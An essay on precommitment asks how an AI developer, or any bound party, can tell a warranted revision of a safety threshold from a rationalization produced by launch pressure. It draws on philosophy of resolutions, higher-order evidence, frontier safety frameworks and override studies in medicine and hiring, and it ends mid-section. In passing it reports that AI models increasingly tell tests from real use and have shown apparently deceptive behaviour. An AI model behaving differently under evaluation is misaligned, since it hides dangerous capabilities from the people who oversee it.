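# Telling Compromised Judgment from a Warranted Change of Mind When a Commitment Comes Due

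## The objection: a bound party may be right to change its mind

Precommitment is a step that a person or organisation takes now to restrict its own later choices. A smoker throws away the cigarettes, a drinker hands the car keys to a friend before the party, or a company publishes a rule about what it will refuse to sell. People bind themselves like this when they expect desire, fear or money to distort their judgment later. The problem arises when the commitment comes due and the bound party reports that it has learned something new and no longer needs to be bound.

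Suppose that in 2024 an AI developer promises not to release any model that crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance, until the developer has matching safeguards (filters, access limits and protection against theft). For biology, the threshold is a score on a set of questions about handling pathogens. Two years later, five weeks before a launch, a new model scores above the threshold. The staff who run the tests review the questions and conclude that the company set the threshold too low. They say that a good textbook answers most of the questions, and that the real obstacle for a novice is laboratory work, which the model helps with very little. They recommend launching on schedule.

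The staff may be right. The company had little experience of such tests when it wrote its policy, and the staff have since learned which questions matter. But the launch date, the rival's product and the revenue forecast all favour the same conclusion, and a team under that much pressure could probably have produced an argument about as good without any new evidence, and without anyone lying. Their change of mind may be a warranted update, meaning that the new evidence supports it and a party without a stake could also reach it. It may instead be a compromised judgment, meaning that pressure, desire or interest produced it and would have done so whatever the evidence.

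### Why Ulysses is the easy case

The usual example of precommitment comes from the *Odyssey*. Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to untie him however hard he begs. In *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture on the politics of self-binding, Pelc (2026) starts from a question for graduate students about how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

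In the poem, the crew have little to puzzle over. The philosopher János Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, attributes this to a "cognitive asymmetry": Ulysses is calm and lucid when he gives the order, and he knows he will be neither when he tries to take it back. The order is also precise, so the crew can carry it out without using their own judgment. And nothing Ulysses could learn from the song would make it a good idea to swim to the island, so he can discount in advance whatever he says when he hears it. The case fits the traditional claim about precommitment, as described in the record of *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003), that a cold decision forestalls hot ones.

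The developer has almost none of these advantages. Its staff could think calmly in 2024 but had little evidence, and by 2026 they have far more evidence but also much worse incentives. The pressure on Ulysses lifts once his ship has passed the island, but the pressure on the developer has no known end, because another launch follows this one. The staff also will not feel that they have gone mad, because temptation can change what people believe is best as well as what they want. The philosopher Richard Holton calls this effect judgment shift. A person whose beliefs have shifted has nothing like Ulysses's ropes to alert them to it.

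### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the objection to precommitment runs like this.

1. People make commitments in ignorance. They cannot know everything that will bear on the choice when it comes.
2. Some later changes of mind are therefore warranted: the bound party has learned something that would have led it to write the commitment differently.
3. Other changes of mind are rationalizations, in which a party finds reasons for a conclusion it has already settled on other grounds, often without noticing. From the inside, a rationalization feels like a discovery.
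4. A party that has discovered something and a party that has rationalized will therefore make the same sincere report, that the evidence has changed.
5. So a commitment strong enough to stop rationalizations also stops warranted updates, and a commitment loose enough to let warranted updates through lets rationalizations through as well.

It is hard to dispute that people commit themselves in ignorance and that some of them later learn better. The argument depends mostly on its third step, which covers only how matters look to the bound party at the moment of decision. The conclusion needs more than that, because someone else might still be able to tell a discovery from an excuse, either by reading a note written two years earlier or by examining the same data as a stranger. The conclusion therefore holds for any commitment from which the bound party can release itself on its own word, but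 whether it holds for others is an open question.

This also shows the problem with the obvious repair, an escape clause that lets the party set the commitment aside under a stated condition. Such a clause may help if the condition is a fact that others can check. But a clause that amounts to "unless we judge the model to be safe" still depends on the judgment in question.

### Two ways to go wrong

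An override is a decision to depart from a rule or commitment in a particular case. Whoever faces one can make two different mistakes.

| | The commitment should still hold | Departing from it is warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **The party keeps it** | Justified restraint: a dangerous model waits for its safeguards | Needless restraint: a safe model waits, users go without it, and a less careful rival may gain |
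| **The party departs from it** | Mistaken override: a dangerous model goes out without the promised safeguards | Justified override: a safe model goes out on time |

The columns depend on the facts about the model, not on anyone's state of mind, so a team with compromised judgment may be right and a scrupulous team may be wrong. It is also hard to tell afterwards which column a decision belonged in. A mistaken override may come to light through the harm it does, but needless restraint may never be detected, because nobody sees what an unreleased model would have done. A release without incident proves little either, since the developer may have been lucky.

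Given the same evidence, a developer that makes its commitments harder to escape will make fewer mistaken overrides but show needless restraint more often. The right balance depends on which mistake is worse. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, argues that legislatures and courts should each hold a veto over laws that one could reasonably think violate fundamental rights, and compares this arrangement to criminal trials, which let more guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones. The kind of error matters more there than the total number. Favoring restraint seems similarly right where a release could help somebody make a weapon, because a company can end a delay whenever it likes but cannot undo an attack. However, a developer that has sat through several pointless delays has a reason to write a weaker promise next time.

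### When the later dissent is honest

The same dispute is older in political theory, where the bound party is a whole people. Many writers have treated a constitution as a people's way of binding itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* recalls Spinoza's example of the Persian kings, who could not repeal an established law even though their subjects worshipped them as gods.

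That book, which shares its title with Pelc's lecture, is by the social theorist Jon Elster. He had analysed self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and later had second thoughts. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits these largely to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that nobody in politics tries to tie their own hands, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. Ulysses had himself tied up, but he also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

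Something similar can happen inside a company. The people who write a safety policy may not be the people who have to ship a product under it two years later. The commitment is then less like a man restraining his own impulses than like one department restraining another, and neither department is the company's true self. The wax that protected Ulysses's rowers from the song also kept them from hearing him, so they would have rowed straight on even if he had found a good reason to change course.

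The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took the objection further in "Precommitment and Disagreement" and elsewhere, arguing against judicial review, the power of courts to strike down statutes. Its defenders often say that judges only hold the people to limits they set for themselves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) answers that people who adopt a bill of rights agree on its words but still disagree about what the words require, so a later majority that reads a right differently has not gone mad. On his view, the Ulysses model works against "aberrations" but gives no reason to hold people to an earlier opinion once they have changed their minds in a genuine disagreement about what is reasonable.

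Kis sets out Waldron's case at length before replying to it, including two further points. The first is that panics pass, so Waldron thinks a compulsory delay would deal with them without giving anyone a veto. For an AI developer, this would only partly help, because a three-month wait would cool a panic but leave the company's financial interest in the launch unchanged. The second point is about the people who enforce the commitment. Ulysses' crew followed an exact instruction, while judges have to interpret abstract principles, so the decision becomes partly theirs. Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* illustrates this with a friend who has promised to keep a drinker's car keys. If the drinker's small child falls ill during the party and nobody else there can drive, the friend, unlike a mechanical lock, has to decide what the promise was for.

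Less of this carries over to the developer than it may seem, because Waldron is describing a society in which most people care about rights and selfish interest does not usually drive their disagreements. A company five weeks from a launch does not fit that description. As David Estlund observed in a 2000 review of *Law and Disagreement*, only disagreement in good faith counts for Waldron, which leaves the problem of where to draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable dissent. The developer's staff cannot draw that line for themselves. Still, Waldron's argument does establish that one cannot dismiss their dissent merely because it came late and contradicts the policy.

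Kis's own reply is that people can have good reason to bind themselves even if none of them will ever lose their wits, provided the procedure they choose is more likely than the alternatives to let correct decisions through. Waluchow (2005), defending judicial review against Waldron in *Constitutions as Living Trees*, adds that responsible people may recognise the limits of their own judgment and welcome review by others who are less encumbered. On this approach, the developer could still change its 2024 threshold, but it would promise to do so only through a procedure more reliable than its own conviction in the last weeks before a launch.

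### If-then commitments in AI

AI developers mostly make their promises as if-then commitments: if a model shows a given capability, they will have specified safeguards in place or stop work. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, without slowing the technology unnecessarily. The developer doesn't have to restrain itself until the dangerous capability appears. Holden Karnofsky (2024) gives a fuller version that includes being ready to delay deployment if necessary.

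Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have published policies built on this pattern. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve such documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. They recommend that a developer pair each measurable level of risk with a measurable level of protection, and pause development or deployment if it cannot reach that protection. They also want thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities may arrive unexpectedly. The staff who find their threshold too low may therefore have noticed this margin working as intended.

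The actual documents fall well short of that design, with a median score of 18%. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so a developer and its critics can disagree about whether the commitment has come due, much as Waldron's citizens disagree about what a right requires. Some commitments have also weakened from one version to the next. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. The distinction may come to matter in law, because a California statute, SB-53, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. They note, however, that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

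Revising a commitment does not prove bad faith. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued for releasing risk policies early and improving them by iteration, as companies do with products. Anyone who follows that advice will have to correct thresholds that turn out to be wrong. By contrast, the forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act as though they had signed commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI system showed what looks like deceptive behaviour. It notes that models have since done or nearly done everything on its list. The list of crossed thresholds fits two readings of the years since 2020. People may have steadily learned which warning signs matter, or they may have gradually let their standards slip by dismissing each warning sign as soon as it appeared.

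Evidence about a model's abilities is often just as indecisive. In September 2024, the Carnegie primer stated that even the most powerful models were not capable enough to pose catastrophic risks of this sort. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. These developers had not established whether their models were dangerous, and they treated that doubt as a reason to add protection, whereas the staff in the imagined case would treat a similar doubt as a reason to launch.

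Better testing may not remove the doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. A developer at its threshold faces much the same choice, but it profits from waiting for proof.

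Three tests might distinguish a warranted update from a compromised judgment without relying on how the matter feels to the bound party. The first is whether the party wrote down, before the pressure began, what would change its mind, and whether that has now happened. The second is whether the new findings meet the evidence threshold for an override, given how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The third is whether an independent reviewer, with nothing to gain or lose by the answer, would look at the same evidence and agree.

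## Can you trust a judgment you expected to be distorted?

Each of these tests relies on something outside the decision-maker's own mind, and someone who feels sure of her reasons may wonder why she needs them. Suppose the head of the developer's testing team helped write the 2024 policy, and expected even then that a launch would distort her judgment. The launch is now five weeks away. She has gone through the pathogen questions and sincerely believes the company set its threshold too low, but she also remembers predicting that she would believe something like this. Philosophers have studied her problem mainly through resolutions, the intentions people form to withstand a temptation they expect.

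### Holding firm by not reopening the question

Judgment shift makes it hard to explain how anyone keeps a resolution. Once a smoker who resolved to quit comes to believe that a cigarette would be best, his own judgment can no longer hold him back.

Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that a resolute person does not judge the matter again. Seriously reconsidering a resolution requires suspending it, which Holton compares to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate to feel the force of the water. Once the bolts are out, nobody can hold the water back. A smoker who has resolved to quit can still remind himself of his resolution and his reasons for it, which Holton calls rehearsal, because this doesn't require suspending the resolution. Working through the case for smoking would convince him, but he doesn't do so, and the new belief never fully forms. He can therefore refuse the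 cigarette without acting against his present judgment.

This assumes that people have some control over what they think about. Holton grants that nobody can obey an instruction not to think of the number two. But most people can easily obey an instruction not to do a long multiplication, because the multiplication takes many steps and they can decline to take them. Talking oneself out of a resolution also takes several steps.

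Some of the evidence comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who offered children one cookie if they rang a bell and two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see either the single cookie or the pair were far worse at waiting than children who could see neither. Many of those who held out sang, covered their eyes or made up games. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies undermined the children's resolve by making them reconsider. That is plausible, but a child who rang the bell may have decided that one cookie was enough or may just have lost patience. A study by Karniol and Miller, which Holton also cites, bears more directly on belief. When the two rewards were roughly comparable, thinking about the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in, because under temptation they judged those benefits less valuable. Thinking about the reward for waiting seemed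 to strengthen their resolve if it was much larger than the other.

Holton thinks it is sometimes right to abandon a resolution. Someone who resolves to go without water for two days out of curiosity, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be stubborn to continue. Holton also says that people don't show weakness of will when they drop a resolution because they have become convinced, even unreasonably, that it rested on a false premise. But the conviction must not be a rationalization triggered by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. The head of testing believes that the 2024 threshold rested on a false premise about what the questions measure, and she wants to know whether her belief is such a rationalization.

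The advice also comes too late for her. Holton says that refusing to reconsider has to come from habit, since a person who is deliberating about whether to reconsider has already begun reconsidering. A smoker can build such a habit and look away from cigarettes, but a tester's job is to look at test results, and the policy itself requires her to study any score above the threshold. By the time she wonders whether to trust herself, she has already formed the belief, and Holton concedes that once someone is reconsidering, the old resolution is only one consideration among many.

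### Whether temptation stops at the first intention

Holton's later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, presents a resolution as a pair of intentions. The smoker intends not to smoke and has a second-order intention not to reconsider the first. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, asks why a temptation strong enough to overturn one of these intentions would not overturn the other too.

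Other philosophers had raised this doubt, and Liberman turns it into an argument based on the principle that if something seems worth doing, the only sensible way of doing it will seem equally worthwhile. Suppose a dieter who has resolved not to eat donuts now sees one.

1. Temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to eat the donut.
2. To eat it on purpose she must intend to, so she seems to have a reason to form that intention.
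3. She cannot consistently intend both to eat it and not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up her original intention.
4. She cannot sensibly give that up without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider.
5. But she also intends not to reconsider, and doing so anyway would mean acting against her own intention. She therefore seems to have a reason to drop the second-order intention too.

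The apparent reason is as strong at the last step as at the first. Adding a third intention to protect the second only lengthens the chain. Willpower does not obviously help either, since Liberman sees no reason to think people have more of it for guarding an intention than for carrying one out. So although people do sometimes resist, Holton's second intention cannot reliably explain how.

The same thing could easily happen in a company. Suppose the developer adds a rule against revising a threshold in the two months before a launch. Anyone who wants an exception to the threshold has an equally good reason to want an exception to the rule.

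Liberman's own proposal replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People often act against a desire without being irrational, as when they go to work while wanting to be at the beach. The dieter can therefore reconsider without first getting rid of the desire, so the last step in the chain fails. Her wish to be someone who carries out her plans also supports the desire. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire as easily as any other, and that being effective does not mean sticking to every plan. A runner who follows a training schedule obsessively is likely to end up injured or burnt out. The reply is especially strong in the developer's case, because its staff can tell themselves that a company serious about safety corrects its mistakes. Their wish to be that sort of company then supports departing from the policy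 as readily as keeping it.

### What the earlier decision is worth

Even if the head of testing has reopened the question, her earlier commitment may still give her a reason to keep it. Angela Sun argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that a resolution gives a person a new reason to act, much as a promise does. Sun starts with Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who resolves to quit but finds at the gaming table the next day that his resolution no longer restrains him. He has sincerely changed his mind, so he is not acting against his own judgment. Sun thinks he has misjudged his reasons, because he has left out the one he created by resolving.

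A familiar objection, which philosophers call bootstrapping, is that this would let people make a foolish act reasonable merely by deciding on it. Sun answers that nobody raises this objection against promises, and that resolutions can lapse in the same ways. If I promise to meet your flight and the airline cancels it, I no longer have a reason to drive to the airport. Bales and Handfield (2021), in *Resolutions provide reasons*, defend a similar view using the example of the Cookie Monster, who resolves to eat cookies only at weekends and on Monday believes that he could stop after one. They say that a resolution gives a reason only if the person formed it rationally and is still rational to keep it. How much it takes to release someone depends on the resolution. A resolution to give up an addictive drug should be very hard to set aside, while a small pay rise is enough to undo a choice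 between two equally good jobs.

A safety policy surely belongs nearer to the drug than to the jobs. But Bales and Handfield also treat new information as the standard ground for reconsidering, and the head of testing believes she has new information. Sun suggests a rule of thumb that is more useful to her, which is not to reconsider when the prompting comes from the circumstances the resolution was made to avoid. If someone has resolved to watch a single episode before working, a cliffhanger is not a good reason to watch another, since she knew there would be one. She may watch another if she learns that her deadline is later than she thought. The rule is harder to apply to the developer, whose staff have learned something about the questions but went looking for it because a launch was near.

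In *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement*, Dashiell Shulman proposes that a tempted person treat the conflict with her past judgment as she would treat a disagreement with somebody else. Her earlier self's disagreement might then defeat her present judgment, or at least take away her right to be confident in it.

How much weight such an adviser deserves depends on what she knew. Disagreement is most troubling between people who have the same evidence and equally good records, and when the head of testing wrote the 2024 policy, she had not seen the two years of test results that followed. Her earlier self therefore has little to contribute on whether a textbook answers the pathogen questions. But the case for launching also depends on matters that have not changed since 2024, such as how much doubt about a weapon the company should tolerate and how important it is to avoid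 a month's delay. If she now judges those matters differently without new evidence about them, her earlier self is a well-informed critic who was under less pressure. So it would help her to separate the parts of her argument that rest on new findings from the parts that weigh old considerations differently.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Holton's smoker keeps his resolution by not thinking about it. On another approach, a person can think about her resolution as much as she likes, then use higher-order evidence to decide how far to believe her conclusion. Higher-order evidence is evidence about the reliability of one's own thinking.

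The standard example is a pilot, called Aisha in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*. She reads her instruments and maps and calculates, correctly, that she has enough fuel. Then she notices that she is flying at an altitude with a great risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at that altitude reach the right answer only 50% of the time. Her altitude doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank, but it does affect how much she should trust her calculation, and most people would think her reckless if she flew on as confidently as before.

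Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes several such cases. A hospital doctor who learns that he has been awake for 36 hours lowers his confidence in a diagnosis until he has rechecked it. A volunteer solves an easy logic puzzle, then hears that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people fail such puzzles without noticing anything wrong. He should become much less sure of his answer, even if he is one of the 20% the drug doesn't affect. A friend who solved the same puzzle without drinking the coffee has no such reason for doubt, although they share all the same information. Launch pressure seems to work the same way. It gives the head of testing a reason to doubt her conclusion, but gives no such reason to an outsider who works through the data and reaches the same conclusion.

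She cannot settle the doubt by checking the argument and finding it sound. If the drugged volunteer went through the puzzle again and announced that his reasoning was fine, he would be relying on the ability that is in doubt. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, concludes that a person must assess her reliability independently of the reasoning in question. An exhausted doctor, for example, cannot dismiss his fatigue on the ground that the patient's chart supports the dose he chose.

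He may, however, use facts about his reasoning that would count in his favour whether or not the reasoning was correct. Christensen's example is a multiple-choice test that contains decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. A student is drawn to answer C, then has a flash of insight, sees that C is a decoy and chooses A. Her equally able friend chooses C. The student may stay confident, since people who believe they have spotted a decoy are usually right on tests like this. Christensen then changes the example so that the test also contains correct answers that look like decoys, and the friend has been right as often as the student in past disagreements of this sort. The student is no longer entitled to her confidence, although her reasoning and her flash of insight are the same as before.

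The head of testing had a similar experience. She saw a score above the threshold, first took it as a warning, and then realised that the questions measure book knowledge rather than laboratory skill. How much she should trust that realisation depends on how often such realisations are correct when teams have them shortly before a launch. She cannot learn this by going over the questions again.

### Discounting a judgment that may be right

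Aisha's calculation was correct, and the head of testing may be correct too. Rioux (2022) takes up this harder possibility in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*. Liam has resolved not to drink at a friend's wedding because he is running a marathon two days later. Celebrating with his friends turns out to be better than he expected, and on the facts he now has, a drink really is the better choice. But Liam knows that committed runners often misjudge this at parties and regret it afterwards, and he cannot tell whether he is one of them. Rioux thinks he should still keep his resolution. The new considerations are real, but he cannot weigh them reliably, so he can act only on the reasons he had before the wedding. Rioux compares him to a skilled archer who decides not to shoot because the light is bad, even though the arrow might well have hit.

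Christensen acknowledges that not everyone accepts this. It seems odd to forbid someone to rely on evidence in front of her that she may be assessing impeccably. Christensen also admits that if a person who reasoned perfectly applied the discount, she would end up with a belief that does not match what her evidence supports.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield has done much to explain why this drawback may be worth accepting. Many theories hold that believing rationally means following the best plan. *Best Laid Plans* quotes her definition of the best plan as the one with the highest expected accuracy for a person who actually follows it. In a 2015 paper, Schoenfield argued that anyone who holds certain common views about higher-order evidence cannot accept this account. The alternative is to ask which plan is best to make, given that the person who makes it may fail to carry it out.

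Suppose that the dials settle whether Aisha has enough fuel, and that we measure her inaccuracy by the square of the gap between her confidence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A pilot who planned to be 99% confident in whatever the dials support, and followed that plan perfectly, would have an inaccuracy of only 0.0001. But if Aisha makes that plan at altitude, she will be 99% confident in the wrong answer half the time, and her average inaccuracy will be (0.0001 + 0.9801) / 2, or about 0.49. If she plans instead to be 50% confident in whatever she concludes, her inaccuracy will be 0.25. More generally, if her conclusions are right in a proportion *r* of cases and she holds them with confidence *c*, her expected inaccuracy is *r*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *r*)*c*². This is lowest when *c* equals *r*, so her confidence should match her reliability.

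The developer faced a similar choice of plans in 2024. "Depart from the threshold whenever the evidence supports it" would be an excellent plan to follow. But the staff can only depart whenever the evidence seems to them to support it, and they would be judging that five weeks before a launch. Whether that is a good plan to make depends on how reliable their judgment is under those conditions, and on how bad it would be to depart from the threshold wrongly or to keep it wrongly.

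### The worry that this dismisses too much

If a person may set aside her present judgment because she expected it to be distorted, she could apparently set aside any argument she dislikes. Holton borrows some of his advice on resisting temptation from Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who told believers not to dwell on evil thoughts. The technique that helps a smoker resist cigarettes can also help a member of a sect resist well-founded doubts. Requiring that somebody predicted the distortion in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the sect's leader may have correctly warned on the first day that doubts would come.

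A pilot is trained to distrust her judgment at a certain altitude, whether she concludes that she has enough fuel or too little. The sect leader, by contrast, warns against a conclusion, so the warning applies to every doubt, however well-founded and whatever the circumstances. A prediction that deserves weight specifies conditions that anybody can check, and it leaves open what the person will conclude when those conditions don't hold. The head of testing's prediction did this because it was about launches. If she had reached the same view of the questions in a month with nothing to release, the prediction would have given her no reason to doubt that view.

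Unlike thin air, launch pressure pushes judgment in a known direction, toward launching. If her review had shown the model to be more dangerous than the score suggested, she would have had little reason to think the deadline had produced that result.

There should also be some evidence from other cases that the condition distorts judgment. Aisha has a figure of 50%. A sect member has only the leader's word, and no record of doubters who later proved mistaken. The head of testing is in between, with good general reasons to think that money and deadlines affect judgment but no figure for how often teams like hers go wrong.

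An allegation of distortion made after the judgment is much weaker. Once the staff have recommended a launch, a critic can say they support it only because of the revenue. The critic chose this explanation already knowing which conclusion it had to discredit, and a motive can be found for nearly any opinion. For example, the people who wrote the 2024 policy may have wanted to impress a regulator. The allegation may still be true, so the company has a reason to find out whether the staff were under pressure and whether it affected their work. Until someone has done that, the allegation does not justify the kind of discount that altitude does.

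The discount also requires less than the objection implies. The sleepless doctor becomes less sure of the dose and checks it again, without concluding that it is wrong, whereas the sect member treats the doubt as refuted. The head of testing would likewise keep the commitment in force while someone examines her argument, which could still turn out to be right.

Rioux makes an exception for people who have good grounds to think they are better placed now than when they made the resolution. The philosopher David Gauthier gives the example of a boy who resolves before adolescence never to be susceptible to the charms of women. When he grows up, he is under no rational pressure to keep that resolution. The head of testing will be inclined to see herself in this young man, and she may be right about the pathogen questions. But she looks more like Liam at the wedding when she judges whether her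 findings are strong enough to justify launching in five weeks. Two years of experience have taught her what the questions measure without reducing her stake in that judgment.

### What she can learn by looking inward

Even if the head of testing examines herself honestly, she may not be able to settle the matter. In experiments by the psychologist Dan Simon and his colleagues, people who were working towards a decision re-rated the evidence to fit the decision that was emerging, and considerations that had seemed to conflict came to look as if they agreed. If this happens to her, she will find that the textbook comparison, the laboratory obstacle and the modest help the model gives all seem to favour launching. She will take their agreement as a sign that she has judged well, although some of it may be a product of the decision.

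Work by the psychologist Emily Pronin suggests that people readily see bias in others but tend not to see it in their own judgments, even when they know about such effects. When a bias works by making some facts seem more important, the person notices the facts but not the bias, just as Aisha does not feel hypoxic. If the head of testing searches her mind for signs of pressure and finds only reasons, she has learned very little, since she would find the same thing whether or not pressure had distorted her judgment.

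The two findings show only that her sense of having weighed everything fairly is poor evidence that she did. She may still be right, because evidence can come to look one-sided when it is one-sided, and a person who detects no bias in herself may have none.

By introspection, she can know that she is sincere, that she wants the launch to go ahead, and that she is in the situation she once predicted. She can also list her reasons and usually say which are new. But to find out whether her judgment is compromised, she would have to know what she would have concluded from different evidence, and she cannot observe that. The closest she can get is to ask whether she would have checked if the questions were too easy to reveal a real danger had the score fallen just below the threshold. She will probably feel that she would have. The company's files are a better guide, because they contain past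 scores low enough to permit a launch and should show whether anyone reviewed the questions in those cases.

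## How often overrides prove right in medicine, hiring, courts and aviation

The developer's files may show whether its staff question low scores as readily as high ones, but they will contain few cases in which anyone set a threshold aside. To judge such a case, it would help to know how often experts prove right when they override a rule. Doctors, hiring managers, judges and pilots do this every day, and researchers have studied large numbers of these decisions.

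### The man with the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, gave the standard example of an override that is plainly right. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody who knows him learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not include broken legs, and any sensible person would now bet that he will stay at home.

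A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is easy to verify, almost settles the question by itself, and is missing from the formula. Most of the reasons people give for overruling a formula lack at least one of these features. The man may have looked tired at lunch, but tired people often go to the cinema. He may dislike crowds, but a formula that uses his past visits already reflects that.

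Real exceptions are also rarer than they seem, because a good rule has few of them. Suppose the formula is right about 90 of every 100 men for whom it predicts a visit. Someone who overrules it for 30 of them will be wrong at least 20 times, even if he spots all ten who stay at home, and he will probably remember his correct overrides more than his mistakes.

### Doctors and drug-safety alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and shows an alert if it detects a problem. The doctor can usually override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway. Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 such alerts on about two million orders for outpatients. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises their results and reports that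 53% of the overrides were appropriate. The figure ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies. The same team later studied hospital inpatients and found that about 60% of overrides were appropriate.

Figures from other hospitals are very different. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that between 29.4% and 100% of alert overrides were appropriate, depending on the study.

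An override counted as "appropriate" here if a reviewer approved it. Pharmacists or physicians read the patient's record and applied criteria that the researchers had drawn up from guidelines and clinical experience. The reviewers agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They therefore applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too lenient. The doctors' most common reasons were that the patient had tolerated the drug before and that they would monitor the patient. Earlier tolerance is close to a broken-leg case, because it is a fact in the record that the software ignored. A plan to monitor the patient justifies the override only if the doctor follows through and would catch the harm in time.

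The reviewers' verdicts seem to correspond to actual harm to patients. Five of the 23 studies also looked for injuries from the drugs, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. In one hospital's intensive care units, there were 16.5 possible or definite injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 for every 100 appropriate ones.

The share of overrides judged appropriate depends partly on which cases a study samples. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 68.2% of 496 overrides in primary care were appropriate, but its sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often. Such people may be careless, or they may treat patients for whom the alerts are mostly useless. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that only 29.4% of overrides of kidney alerts were appropriate, and that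 frequent overriders did slightly worse than the rest. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians dropped an order when the alert appeared and then entered it again. A study that reviews only overrides cannot detect needless restraint, where a doctor obeys an alert that she should have ignored.

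Poor alert rules explain much of the doctors' overriding. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner triggered nearly half of all the alerts, and the software often ignored facts about the individual patient.

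The quality of the alerts also affected how often overrides proved right at another hospital. Two of the studies that Poly and colleagues list cover kidney alerts in its intensive care units. Reviewers approved 27% of the overrides from 2009 to 2011 and 87.5% of those from 2016 and 2017. In between, the hospital had replaced a system tailored by its own staff with a commercial one, which raised many trivial alerts about electrolytes such as potassium. The increase probably came mainly from worse alerts rather than better judgment by the doctors.

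### Managers and a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, judged hiring decisions by how long each new worker stayed in the job, a firmer standard than a reviewer's approval. They studied 15 firms that had adopted an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Turnover is expensive for these firms because they pay for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who leave do so within 99 days.

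The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. After the test was introduced, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires, and on average they made 22% of the exceptions open to them. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate went with workers staying about 6% to 7% less time, even among managers at the same location. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired better workers.

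The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has declined appears to have overruled the test. To reduce this risk, Hoffman and colleagues looked separately at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, and the result held. Because a manager might also have met an unusually weak set of green applicants, they compared workers hired as exceptions with better-scoring applicants whom the same manager had passed over and the firm had hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds.

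At the six firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised it by any sizeable amount. This is some evidence against the possibility that managers had accepted shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

A bad test would not easily explain these results. The test was a modest predictor of how long workers stayed. Among those who had left, workers rated green had stayed only 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. But introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%, and locations that made more exceptions gained less. Hoffman and colleagues cannot say what share of the exceptions were right, and some managers may well have had good reasons. They also caution that a manager's private impressions could be more useful in skilled work.

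### Judges and a risk score

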